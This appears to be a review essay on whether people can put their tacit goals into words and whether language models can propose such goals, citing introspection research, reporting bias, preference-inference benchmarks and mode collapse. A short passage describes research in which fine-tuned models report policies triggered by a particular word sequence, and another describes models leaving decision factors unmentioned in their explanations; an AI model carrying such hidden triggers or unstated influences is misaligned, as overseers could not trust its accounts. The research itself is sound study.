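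According to Newell and Shanks, a good test of awareness must cover information that matters to the decision, be given promptly, present the same cues people had when they chose, and keep out distortions such as the wish to look sensible. They argue that many famous studies don't meet these criteria and that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. They add that later research has shown that people can predict their own responses better than observers can. Other psychologists reanalysed the job-applicant data and concluded that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

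K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports by distinguishing thinking aloud from explaining afterwards. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report what they are attending to, often reliably. People asked afterwards why they did something may have to infer the answer, especially if they never paid attention to the cause. Asking "Why did you pick that one?" is therefore a poor way to find out what a person can put into words. An assistant might learn more from a woman who talks as she looks through photographs than from one who explains her selection the next day.

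### How well people can report what matters to them

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's reports on choices that they had better reasons for making. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each person's choices. A similar study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

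The reported and fitted weights agreed well. The correlation within each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which makes an accurate report easy. Without participants who used only one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers according to how accurately they inferred the weights. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, clearly lower than those of the people who had made the choices. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their judgements no better than observers do. The results also surprised specialists. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average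 correlation for homes. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Some had weighed all the attributes together, while others had used shortcuts, such as counting how many attributes favoured each home. Between 35 and 47 percent of participants identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. People can therefore find it easier to report a goal than to report how they pursue it.

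The experiment gives strong evidence that people can say how much they care about considerations someone has already named, but little evidence about whether they can name those considerations themselves. The nine attributes were on the screen throughout, and homes could differ only in those attributes. The design can't detect whether a participant cares about something else, such as how the light falls in a hallway. The researchers acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly, as they usually are in life. They also asked participants to describe their choices in their own words, but the paper does not analyse these descriptions, and the participants had already seen the listed attributes in all 100 choices.

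### Motives that people don't recognise in themselves

Psychologists study wants more directly in research on implicit motives. An implicit motive is a lasting tendency to seek a certain kind of satisfaction. According to the theory, it operates without the person's awareness. To measure one, researchers show people pictures of social situations and ask them to make up stories. Trained scorers then count signs of the motive in the stories. For example, a writer whose characters keep trying to beat a record might score highly for achievement. The same people also fill in questionnaires about what they want.

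Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined studies that had used both stories and self-descriptions, covering 56 separate samples and 6,151 people. They looked at the needs for achievement, affiliation (close and friendly relationships) and power (having an effect on others). After they corrected for measurement error, the overall correlation between the two methods was 0.13, so the two shared about 1.7 percent of their variation. The correlation was 0.139 for achievement, 0.116 for affiliation and 0.038 for power, and they could not distinguish the figure for power from zero.

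Köllner and Schultheiss take this as evidence that people have two largely separate motivational systems. One is emotional and hidden from introspection, and the other consists of the values and goals that people ascribe to themselves. If they are right, asking someone what drives her will reveal little about the motives that appear in her stories.

A low correlation can also arise because the two methods measure different things. The meta-analysis compares scores from stories with scores from questionnaires, neither of which records how people live. Köllner and Schultheiss cite an earlier meta-analysis on impulsivity, in which self-reports and laboratory tasks correlated only 0.097. Questionnaires and performance tests often agree poorly, and this doesn't have to mean that the tests have found something people can't say. Most of the samples in Köllner and Schultheiss's meta-analysis consisted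 of students, and the correlations for individual samples ranged from −0.21 to 0.61.

Even on the researchers' own interpretation, these motives are easy to express. A language model can write "wants to have an effect on other people" about someone who would deny it. A man who volunteers to run every committee may say that he does it out of duty and be unable to report his need for power, but a proposer could list that need, and his behaviour could then raise its probability. A tacit goal in this sense can therefore have a low difficulty of description $d$, and an outside proposer might be better at naming it than the person who has it.

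### What experts leave out

Experts have long practice in applying standards, so they should be a good source of tacit goals. Richard Clark, who studied how experts pass on their knowledge, and his colleagues reported that experts leave out many of their decisions when they describe their work. People often put the share at about 70 percent, but any such estimate requires a fuller description to compare with the expert's first one. Researchers usually get the fuller description by interviewing several experts in a more structured way, asking what they decided at each step and what would have changed that decision.

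The steps counted as omitted are therefore ones that some expert eventually put into words. A surgeon who explains an operation to a student may not mention how she decides whether to continue, because she no longer notices making the decision, but she may answer clearly if a colleague asks about it at the right moment. Such omissions show that a single open question gets an incomplete account. They don't show how much careful interviewing would still miss, because whatever it missed would also be absent from the fuller description.

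Many of the omissions also concern how to do the work, while the surgeon's goal for the patient may be perfectly clear. Researchers have studied the standards experts apply by comparing what experts say they rely on with what their judgements imply. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of such studies by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. Most of the participants were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients or stockbrokers assessing shares. In every study that allowed a comparison, the review found serious discrepancies between the weight participants said they gave each factor and the weight they actually gave it.

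Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all the studies found at least some agreement. They attributed this to training. A stockbroker has learned how much weight to give to earnings and growth, so he can recite the rule without observing himself. They proposed comparing his account of his own judgements with his account of what a neighbouring stockbroker would do. Only the extra accuracy of the first would be evidence of self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues later ran a related check with their observers, and the people who had made the choices were more accurate than the observers. They also argue that early studies underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes together. In their own studies, only about 40 percent of participants did so.

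### Preferences that form during the choice

Unlike the goals discussed so far, some preferences may not exist until a person has to choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic studied this with pairs of bets. In an invented example, one bet gives a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and the other a 10 percent chance of winning $95. Given a pair like this, many people prefer to play the first bet but would demand a higher price to sell the second. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

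Someone who reverses her preference in this way has no fixed preference between the two bets, since neither "values the first bet more" nor "values the second bet more" describes her in both situations. If a proposer lists neither, it would be a mistake to count the omission as expressibility bias.

A preference can depend on context and still be stable. A woman may want a quiet restaurant when she eats with her mother and a lively one when she eats with friends. Her goal is stable, but it takes two clauses to state. Each further condition makes the description longer, so such goals could well suffer from expressibility bias. Researchers can distinguish them from preferences formed on the spot by putting the person in the same situation several times and varying details she would consider irrelevant, such as the wording of the question. If her choice changes with those details, a longer description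 of her goal won't help.

Schilbach's (2020) MIT economics lecture, *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, covers Nisbett and Wilson's work and an effect that economists call coherent arbitrariness. In the standard experiment, participants first consider whether they would buy something at a price taken from an arbitrary number, such as the last digits of their social security number. Those with higher numbers then tend to offer more. But participants also price other goods sensibly in relation to the first, offering more for a better bottle of wine than for a worse one. Someone who saw only the later prices might conclude that the buyer had always held a consistent set of values. Consistent choices alone therefore do not show that a person had a tacit goal all along.

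Asking people for reasons can also change what they prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than students who simply rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both exercises moved the students' preferences further from expert opinion.

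Expert opinion is an imperfect standard, partly because ratings that pool several judges lose what is peculiar to each one's taste. A student can like a jam that experts dislike without being mistaken about her own enjoyment. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning changed students' ratings, but doesn't prove that it took them away from their real goals. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that such reasoning can do harm. They suggest that people left alone often form satisfactory preferences, but that a reason that happens to come to mind can lead them away from these. If the reasons that come to mind are mostly the ones that are easy to say, asking people to explain themselves could replace a goal that is hard to express with one that is easy. The person would then sincerely agree with a candidate goal that didn't describe her before the conversation.

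### How much is unsayable?

Nobody has measured what share of people's goals can't be put into words, and the usual experiments are badly suited to measuring it. To show that something affects a choice, researchers normally vary it, so they have to know what it is first. They can find that shoppers respond to an item's position or that a questionnaire misses a need for power, but they can already describe both of these in words. If neither the participant nor the researcher can describe a standard, its effect will usually end up in the part of the behaviour that the study leaves unexplained.

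The evidence suggests that leaving a goal unstated is a poor sign that someone cannot state it. People leave out what they assume the listener knows, and experts can supply decisions they left out when asked better questions. When someone names the relevant attributes, most people can say fairly accurately which ones they care about. So for everyday requests such as shopping or collecting a coat, many more goals probably go unstated because nobody asked about them than because people could not state them. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, since none of these studies sampled everyday goals and counted how many fell into each group.

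Some goals are probably hard to describe, especially where people judge by comparison with things they remember. Newell and Shanks describe experiments in which people learn to sort strings of items that follow a hidden rule. The participants can't state the rule, but they may be accepting strings that resemble ones they have already seen rather than using the rule. The woman who keeps photographs that "look like her sister" may be doing something similar. Her explanation could be truthful and still not help a stranger, who doesn't share her memories of her sister.

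Such standards should matter more when people choose music, furniture or a turn of phrase than when they choose a cheaper brand of flour. Researchers could test this directly by interviewing people carefully, then asking strangers to predict such choices from people's own descriptions, without a table of attributes. If the strangers predicted badly but people chose consistently when offered the same options again, the descriptions would have missed something stable. The researchers would then have to rule out poor interviewing before concluding that it can't be put into words.

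## Do language models name the goals that people leave unsaid?

A language model could propose a goal that a person never mentions, because it may have learned from text what people usually want. But the people who wrote that text also left out what they expected their readers to know.

### What writers leave out

Reporting bias is a mismatch between how often something happens and how often people write about it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

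Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave obvious things unsaid. People usually say only as much as their listeners need, a habit that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975, and they prefer subjects that interest others. Someone might therefore mention a blue pencil but not a yellow one. Gordon and Van Durme also list basic knowledge that hardly anyone writes down, including that people do things for reasons, such as getting food or avoiding suffering.

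A model that ranked goals by how often people write about them would overrate the unusual ones. It might suggest that a man at the dry cleaner's wants a wine stain removed from a wedding dress before it suggests that he wants his coat cleaned.

Reporting bias differs from expressibility bias, though. The goals that reporting bias hides tend to be common and obvious, and most are easy to put into words, so they have a high share $h$ and a low difficulty $d$. Reporting bias could even mask an expressibility bias. If a proposer missed both obvious goals, which people rarely write down, and tacit goals, which are hard to put into words, its omissions might show no trend with difficulty.

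### Do larger models fill the gaps?

Text also contains indirect evidence of what people leave out. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which only makes sense if dropped glasses often break. Complaints can reveal goals in the same way. A customer who writes that her coat came back with a muddy hem reveals a standard that satisfied customers never mention. Characters in stories act on motives that the narrator doesn't state, and a model that has learned something about those motives will predict the next sentence better.

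This evidence helps less with tacit goals. If a baker complains that a batch of dough "felt wrong", her readers learn that she has a standard but not what it is. A written record of which dough she sent back also leaves out how the dough felt. Records of choices can convey more when the thing chosen is text. An editor's revisions, for example, show both what she rejected and what she preferred.

Early language models recovered some of what writers leave out. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The person is ...", then compared the models' scores for different verbs with how often people do these things in a lifetime. The models gave better estimates than word counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events such as dying. Overall, the models were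 further from real life than the word counts were, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2, compared with 2.94 for the counts. When a prompt described a man turning on a tap, versions of GPT-2 wrote that water gushed out of the sink, but also that a fire broke out and that the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

Those models were tiny by current standards. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested whether greater size solves the problem, using models that connect images with text. People who write captions rarely say where one object is relative to another, how many objects there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. The researchers estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, express a spatial relation. They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP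 that varied in size and amount of training data. Larger versions were no better at spatial relations or at telling before from after, and barely better at absence. They improved at counting, which captions mention more often, but would have needed several orders of magnitude more computation to match people.

Several commercial models did much better on the same tests. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6 percent on spatial relations and 97.0 percent on before and after, but only 64.7 percent on absence. The researchers put human accuracy at 100 percent on all three. They couldn't tell whether size or better data explained these results, because the companies don't publish their training data. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3 percent on spatial relations. These models are all at least about two years old, so the scores are weak evidence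 about the best current ones. Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that the trends in their 32 versions might not hold at much larger scales.

The researchers then asked people to caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, two captions in 100 mentioned something absent, and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44, so people could supply the information but didn't normally volunteer it. Asking for longer captions only produced more of what people already tended to mention. Training data that GPT-4 had helped to write also contained few mentions of absence or time. By analogy, a proposer may skip an obvious goal unless its prompt asks what the person takes for granted. This evidence is indirect, because the captions described photographs rather than goals.

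### Naming a preference from behaviour

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can name unstated preferences. In its simulated homes, a model sees three recordings of someone doing chores. It then gets an incomplete instruction for a new room, such as "prepare an apple", and has to name the preference that applies, which may be that the person always washes fruit before cutting it. The recordings show several habits at once, so the model must work out which one matters for the new instruction. An answer counts as correct if it matches the researchers' label in keywords and meaning.

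The main experiments covered two kinds of preference. Option-level preferences are about where things go or how to handle them, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge. Sequence-level preferences are about the order of tasks, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, which saw frames from the videos, gave the right option-level preference 63 percent of the time and the right sequence-level preference 52 percent of the time.

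Models that read a written log of the person's actions did much better. GPT-5.5 scored 92 percent at the option level and 78 percent at the sequence level. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is turning what a model sees into words. This is plausible, but no model in the main comparison took the test with both videos and logs, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models. Unfamiliar rooms also made the task harder. When the recordings and the test took place in the same room, Gemini's sequence-level score rose to 68 percent.

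The prompt listed all the possible preferences and told the model to choose one. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well models pick the true preference from a list, not whether they would think of it themselves.

When the researchers withheld the recordings of the person, GPT-5.5 could still identify 82 percent of option-level preferences from the instruction and the scene alone. Most of those preferences must have been fairly conventional, or the scene must have narrowed the choice. At the sequence level, its score fell from 78 to 19 percent without the recordings, so it relied much more on learning about the individual there.

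The researchers first defined all 290 preferences in the benchmark in words, then picked preferences for a planning program to act out in a simulated room. The test therefore could not include a goal that nobody can put into words. Some of the preferences were strange, such as putting fruit on the bed, but strange preferences can still be easy to describe. The benchmark also has 75 action-level preferences for details such as the temperature of the tap water and the thickness of a slice. These come closest to standards that are hard to describe in words, but they too have labels, and the main experiments left them out.

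The lower sequence-level scores may not reflect expressibility bias, even though an order of tasks often takes longer to describe than a place to put something. The models chose from a list, so they never had to compose the description. Following the order of events through several videos is also hard for other reasons, and common sense helps less with it.

### Proposing a goal or picking it from a list

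In another robotics experiment, the system has to propose the goals itself. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI, a system that helps a person cook. The person states some preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and starts cooking. The robot infers the dish from both the words and the actions, and may ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption.

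In the open version, a language model writes the candidate dishes and revises them after each action. In the closed version, the robot receives a list of all 30 recipes the simulated person might make. The researchers ran 967 simulations of each version and also tested GOOD, the dialogue system that keeps a list of goals in words. They counted the unnecessary steps the robot added to the cooking and measured how often the right dish was its first guess or among its top three.

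| System | Source of the goals | Extra steps | Right dish first | Right dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | Language model | 13.44 | 56.69% | 89.75% |
| GOOD | List of 30 recipes | 4.98 | 49.05% | 82.14% |
| BALI without questions | Language model | 4.90 | 57.50% | 98.09% |
| BALI without questions | List of 30 recipes | 1.92 | 62.54% | 88.92% |
| BALI with questions | Language model | 4.10 | 75.20% | 98.77% |
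| BALI with questions | List of 30 recipes | 1.64 | 63.98% | 90.32% |

(Both versions of BALI with questions in the table use the smaller of the two language models that the researchers tried.)

The list of recipes cut the number of extra steps by more than half in every case, but it didn't reliably help the robots identify the dish. With the list, the right dish was less often among the robots' top three guesses, and less often in first place for both GOOD and BALI with questions. This is surprising, because a robot with the complete list can't leave out the right answer. In the later version of GOOD, accuracy on quiz questions had fallen sharply when a language model had to write the options.

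One possible explanation is that a freely worded guess, such as "fruit parfait", is easier to count as correct than a choice between several listed parfaits. The list may also have improved the robot's actions for reasons that have little to do with inferring goals, since a robot that knows the recipes can tell which ingredients might be useful. Even a simple language model that chose each action without tracking goals made 6.20 mistakes with the list, compared with 13.09 without it.

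These results suggest that the proposer rarely left out the right dish. But the researchers fixed the 30 recipes in advance, all for familiar kinds of food such as pasta, salad and smoothies. A language model, GPT-o3, worded the 50 preferences that the simulated people could express, and the researchers matched these with the recipes. Ghose and colleagues write that human goals may be "difficult to articulate", but every goal in the simulation had a name. They also ran three trials with real people, who had to name their own recipes at the end.

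If a man wanted a stew to taste the way his grandmother made it, the robot in this experiment could put "vegetable stew" first on its list, get a perfect accuracy score, and still use the wrong herbs. If he couldn't say what was missing, only his reaction to the taste would reveal the mistake.

### Acting on a preference and describing it

A system might follow a preference without being able to state it, or the reverse. To separate these abilities, Xu and colleagues counted how many actions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn each model's plan into the correct sequence of actions. Gemini's option-level plans needed 8.72 changes on average when it planned directly from the recordings, but only 0.16 when the researchers told it the preference. The correct plans contained about 16 actions, so Gemini could follow these preferences almost perfectly once it knew them.

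For example, when Gemini planned directly from the videos, it often left out washing the fruit before cutting it. The washing took little time on screen. Gemini's plan was much more likely to include turning on the tap when it first had to write down a preference, such as that the person goes to the sink before using the knife, but this preference was easy to put into words.

Most of the improvement at the option level did not depend on writing the preference down. Writing it first reduced the changes from 8.72 to 4.28, and telling Gemini to infer the preference but output only the plan reduced them to 4.56. For sequences, planning directly required 24.51 changes, inferring the preference without stating it required 15.73, and stating it first required 12.10. The smaller Llama 3 model did slightly worse at the option level when it stated the preference. Telling a model to look for a preference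 therefore accounts for much of the benefit, although Gemini may have worked the preference out in words before producing its plan.

Models can sometimes describe a policy that nobody has described to them. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) further trained a model on examples of a pattern of behaviour, such as choosing risky options. The examples did not describe the pattern, but the model could afterwards state that it takes risky options, even with no examples in its prompt. Models could also report different policies for different simulated people, and policies that applied only when a particular sequence of words appeared.

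This is evidence that a model can state goals it has never seen written down. But the training changed the model's own behaviour, whereas a proposer usually has to describe another person after seeing a few of their choices. The results for different simulated people come closer to that task. A taste for risk is also easy to describe, and the researchers knew what a correct description would be. We can't tell from the experiment whether a model that had learned to sort dough as the baker does could explain her standard.

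In other cases, a model's explanation leaves out something that affects its decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for such factors in six models and three tasks, dropping a factor if the model already mentioned it when explaining its decisions. Of the model-factor pairs for which the study reported no hidden effect, it had dropped 83 percent for this reason, and the other 17 percent showed no significant effect. The study also found significant effects from factors that the models didn't mention. A model that doesn't mention a factor may still be able to describe it, however, and the method can only test factors that someone or something has already named.

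### When reasoning in words does harm

When students analysed their reasons, their ratings of jam moved away from experts' ratings. Reasoning in words might also lead a model away from a preference it would otherwise have followed. Ryan Liu and colleagues tested a related idea in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) by having models reason step by step through six kinds of task on which verbal thinking can make people perform worse. The models also performed worse on three of them. One of the three was learning to recognise strings that follow a hidden rule, which is much like the task in experiments where people accept the right strings without being able to state the rule.

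*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested models that write out long chains of reasoning on questions about what other people think. The models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, so some of the extra reasoning was probably doing harm, not just reflecting harder questions. On ambiguous questions, the models tended to search in several directions and "correct" themselves when they shouldn't have.

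The models also tended to start from the available answers and try to justify one. They were better at rejecting wrong answers when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to the options. A model given a long list of possible preferences, as in Xu and colleagues' test, might similarly find a plausible justification for a listed preference when the person's real one was absent.

*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extra reasoning helped models on questions about social intent, where they have to look past the literal meaning of a remark, but hurt them on some questions about physics and the scope of words. Inferring an unstated goal is more like working out what someone means by a remark than like answering the physics questions. Xu and colleagues also found gains from stating a preference first. Together, these results make it unlikely that reasoning in words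 generally makes models worse at understanding people. It might still make them worse at understanding standards like the baker's, which none of these three studies tested.

### Telling a bias from ordinary error

To tell expressibility bias from general inaccuracy, researchers would need to compare hard-to-say goals with easy-to-say goals that are equally common and equally clear from behaviour. They would need a separate comparison for obvious goals that writers leave out, since a model might miss those because of reporting bias.

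The researchers could then give a model examples of a person's choices and measure how well it predicts that person's next choices, and how well a reader can predict them from the model's written candidates alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model predicts 80 percent of choices correctly whether the goal is easy or hard to describe, while its readers predict 77 percent for easy goals and 56 percent for hard ones. The model would then have learned the hard goals well enough to use them but failed to put them into its candidates. If the model's own predictions had also fallen to 56 percent for hard goals, its failure to learn them would be enough to explain the readers' result.

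Testing candidates by prediction also removes the need for a correct label. Xu and colleagues could check an answer against a label because they had defined the preference first, but a goal that nobody has described has no such label. Researchers could instead start from choices that people make consistently, such as how they sort fabrics by touch or photographs by likeness. With fabrics, the model would also need some record of how each one feels, or it would fail for lack of information.

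The test would need several prompts and large samples of candidates, because a proposer that keeps repeating its most common ideas could also miss goals that are easy to state. It should also include descriptions written by the people who made the choices and by skilled interviewers. If readers predicted the choices well from the interviewers' descriptions but badly from the model's, a better proposer could recover much of what was missing. If they predicted badly from both, a short text might not be able to convey the goals, and a longer list of sentences would probably not help much.

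## How varied are the candidates that language models generate?

A longer list of candidate goals helps only if the extra candidates differ from the earlier ones. If a man joined a gym for company, twenty guesses about fitness are no better than one. Mode collapse is the tendency of a model's outputs to cluster around a few typical answers. Most research on it concerns stories, poems and ideas, so it applies to guesses about human goals mainly by analogy.

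### Why samples resemble each other

A language model first learns to predict text, so it gives high probability to whatever people usually write. This alone doesn't have to make it repetitive. If a tenth of the people who wrote about joining a gym mentioned wanting company, a model that had learned their writing perfectly would mention it in a tenth of its samples.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let $C$ be the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, $p$ the distribution of the human answers and $m$ that of the model's. Then

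$$|C(p) - C(m)| \le \sqrt{D(p \,\|\, m)}$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As a model gets closer to the human answers, its rate of repetition must approach theirs. A model that has seen too little data may repeat itself more than people do, or less.

The sampling method can also remove rare answers. When top-p, a common sampling setting, is 0.9, the model chooses each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold at least 90 percent of the probability. A goal that can only begin with a token outside that set cannot appear.

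Developers usually then train the model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these judgements reward typical text. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability that a base model, one without this later training, gave it. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

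The paper then works out what such a preference does to a model. Suppose that several answers are equally good, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for answer $y$. If $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model, the best possible result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

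Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than one, which exaggerates the differences between common and rare answers. Take a base model that gives fitness as the man's reason 90 percent of the time and company 10 percent of the time. If $\gamma$ is 2, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and company falls to about 1.2 percent. The chance that 20 samples never mention it rises from 12 to 78 percent. (The figures are invented.)

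Other evidence also suggests that preference training reduces variety, though less consistently. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. For between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, all the answers generated after preference training had the same meaning. Some of that agreement is desirable, since many factual questions have one right answer. But in the research that Skobelev and colleagues review, some families of models lost the most variety while training on examples. Another study in their review found that preference training made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety when models followed general instructions.

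### How much models repeat themselves

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

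Different models also wrote similar outputs, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may share training data or may have learned from text written by other models. If so, a system that collected candidate goals from several models would gain less variety than expected from the number of models.

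These similarities are hard to interpret without a good standard of comparison. Answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they were about different things. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the original answers and compared pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes its comparison with random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

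Neither study established whether people would have repeated themselves less. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river, which people have done since antiquity. They ran a small pilot to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. The same comparison with people matters for goals, because if nine in ten people join gyms to get fit, a model that proposes "fitness" nine times in ten isn't repeating itself too much.

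In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) compare stories written by language models with human writing. They collected 20,000 stories from four models by different developers, using five short prompts such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories, and at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 percent. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The 11 words were about as rare in amateur stories from Reddit as in the novels.

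One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look there for the source of the habit. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the stage that used example answers to 8.0 percent in the preference stage and 10.9 percent in the final stage of reinforcement learning. A small amount of data in the later stages may therefore have had a large effect, although the comparison doesn't prove that these stories caused the habit.

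Research ideas show a similar pattern. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto reported that only about 200 of 4,000 ideas generated on a topic were not duplicates. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) collected 150 proposed solutions to each research problem from three newer models. The solutions came from only seven or eight fields, even when the prompt asked for ideas from other fields. The solutions varied much more than the fields did, with 57 to 66 percent unique.

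The two measures differ partly because a field is a broader category than a solution. The variety in a list of goals also depends on how broadly the goals are grouped. "Wants to lose weight before the wedding" and "wants to lower his blood pressure" are different goals, but both are about health. A system that books a personal trainer might not need to distinguish them, but one that plans meals would. The percentage of unique answers also tends to fall as the sample grows, so a low percentage in a large sample doesn't by itself show that a model can generate only a few different answers.

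### Rare answers in large samples

A model can produce more than its most common answers. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1,130,888 poems, covering 15 forms and 248 subjects, from 16 models with openly available weights. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems, and the most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50 percent of rhymes, depending on the model. In a much smaller collection of published human poems, the figure was 12 percent.

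Yet each model used between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs. The researchers asked for original poems but left each model's sampling settings at their defaults. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models have large vocabularies but regularly use only a small part of them. This is good evidence that a model can produce things that don't appear in a short sample, so a proposer that never mentions company in 20 samples may well mention it in 2,000.

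The study provides less evidence about repeating one prompt, because the researchers used 70,680 different prompts and each model wrote roughly one poem per prompt. A request for a haiku about prison naturally produces different words from a request for a ballad about the sea. Goal inference more often starts from a single situation. It is also easier to find a rare rhyme in a million poems than to recognise a useful goal among a million candidates, and a system would have to score every candidate.

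Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people directly and found further evidence against a fixed limit on variety. Using three surveys of people's opinions and values, including the World Values Survey, they divided the chance that two of a model's answers matched by the chance that two people's answers matched. A ratio of 2 means that the model effectively has half as many choices as people do. Three of the four small models they tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, but all four came close to 1 after enough further training on human answers. On programming tasks, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some wrote more varied programs than people did.

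Language models can therefore avoid mode collapse. But the survey experiment needed thousands of people's answers to known questions, and people can only give such answers about goals they can state. Matching their answers would make the variety of stated goals more realistic, but it would not add tacit goals.

### How many samples would find a missing goal?

Let $s$ be the chance that a single sample states goal $g$. If the samples are independent, all $K$ of them miss it with probability $(1-s)^K$. The chance $q(g)$ that at least one candidate states the goal is then

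$$q(g) = 1 - (1-s)^K$$

If one sample in a hundred contains the goal, 20 samples all miss it 82 percent of the time and 200 samples all miss it 13 percent of the time. If only one sample in ten thousand contains it, 200 samples all miss it 98 percent of the time. A system needs about $3/s$ samples for a 95 percent chance of finding a rare goal, where $s$ is the fraction of samples that contain it. That is 300 samples in the first case and 30,000 in the second.

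The calculation changes if the proposer sees its earlier candidates, as GOOD's proposer does. Let $s_i$ be the chance that candidate $i$ states the goal, given that none of the earlier ones did. The chance of missing it every time is now the product

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_K)$$

Suppose that ten common goals each have a 9 percent chance of appearing in a sample and ten rare goals each have a 1 percent chance. Twenty independent samples would miss any particular rare goal 82 percent of the time, but twenty proposals without repeats would include every goal. Avoiding repeats helps less when there are more rare goals. If the rare goals' combined 10 percent chance were split evenly among a thousand goals, 200 proposals without repeats would include at least 190 of them and miss any particular one up to 81 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for 200 independent samples.

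Seeing earlier candidates can also make later ones less varied. After three candidates about health, a model may treat health as the theme of the list and write a fourth. The later values of $s_i$ then fall, and the list may never include company.

$s$ can also differ greatly between prompts. If one wording of a question brought up the goal in 2 percent of samples and another never did, a system that chose one wording at random and took 200 samples would miss the goal about 51 percent of the time. Taking 100 samples with each wording would lower that to 13 percent.

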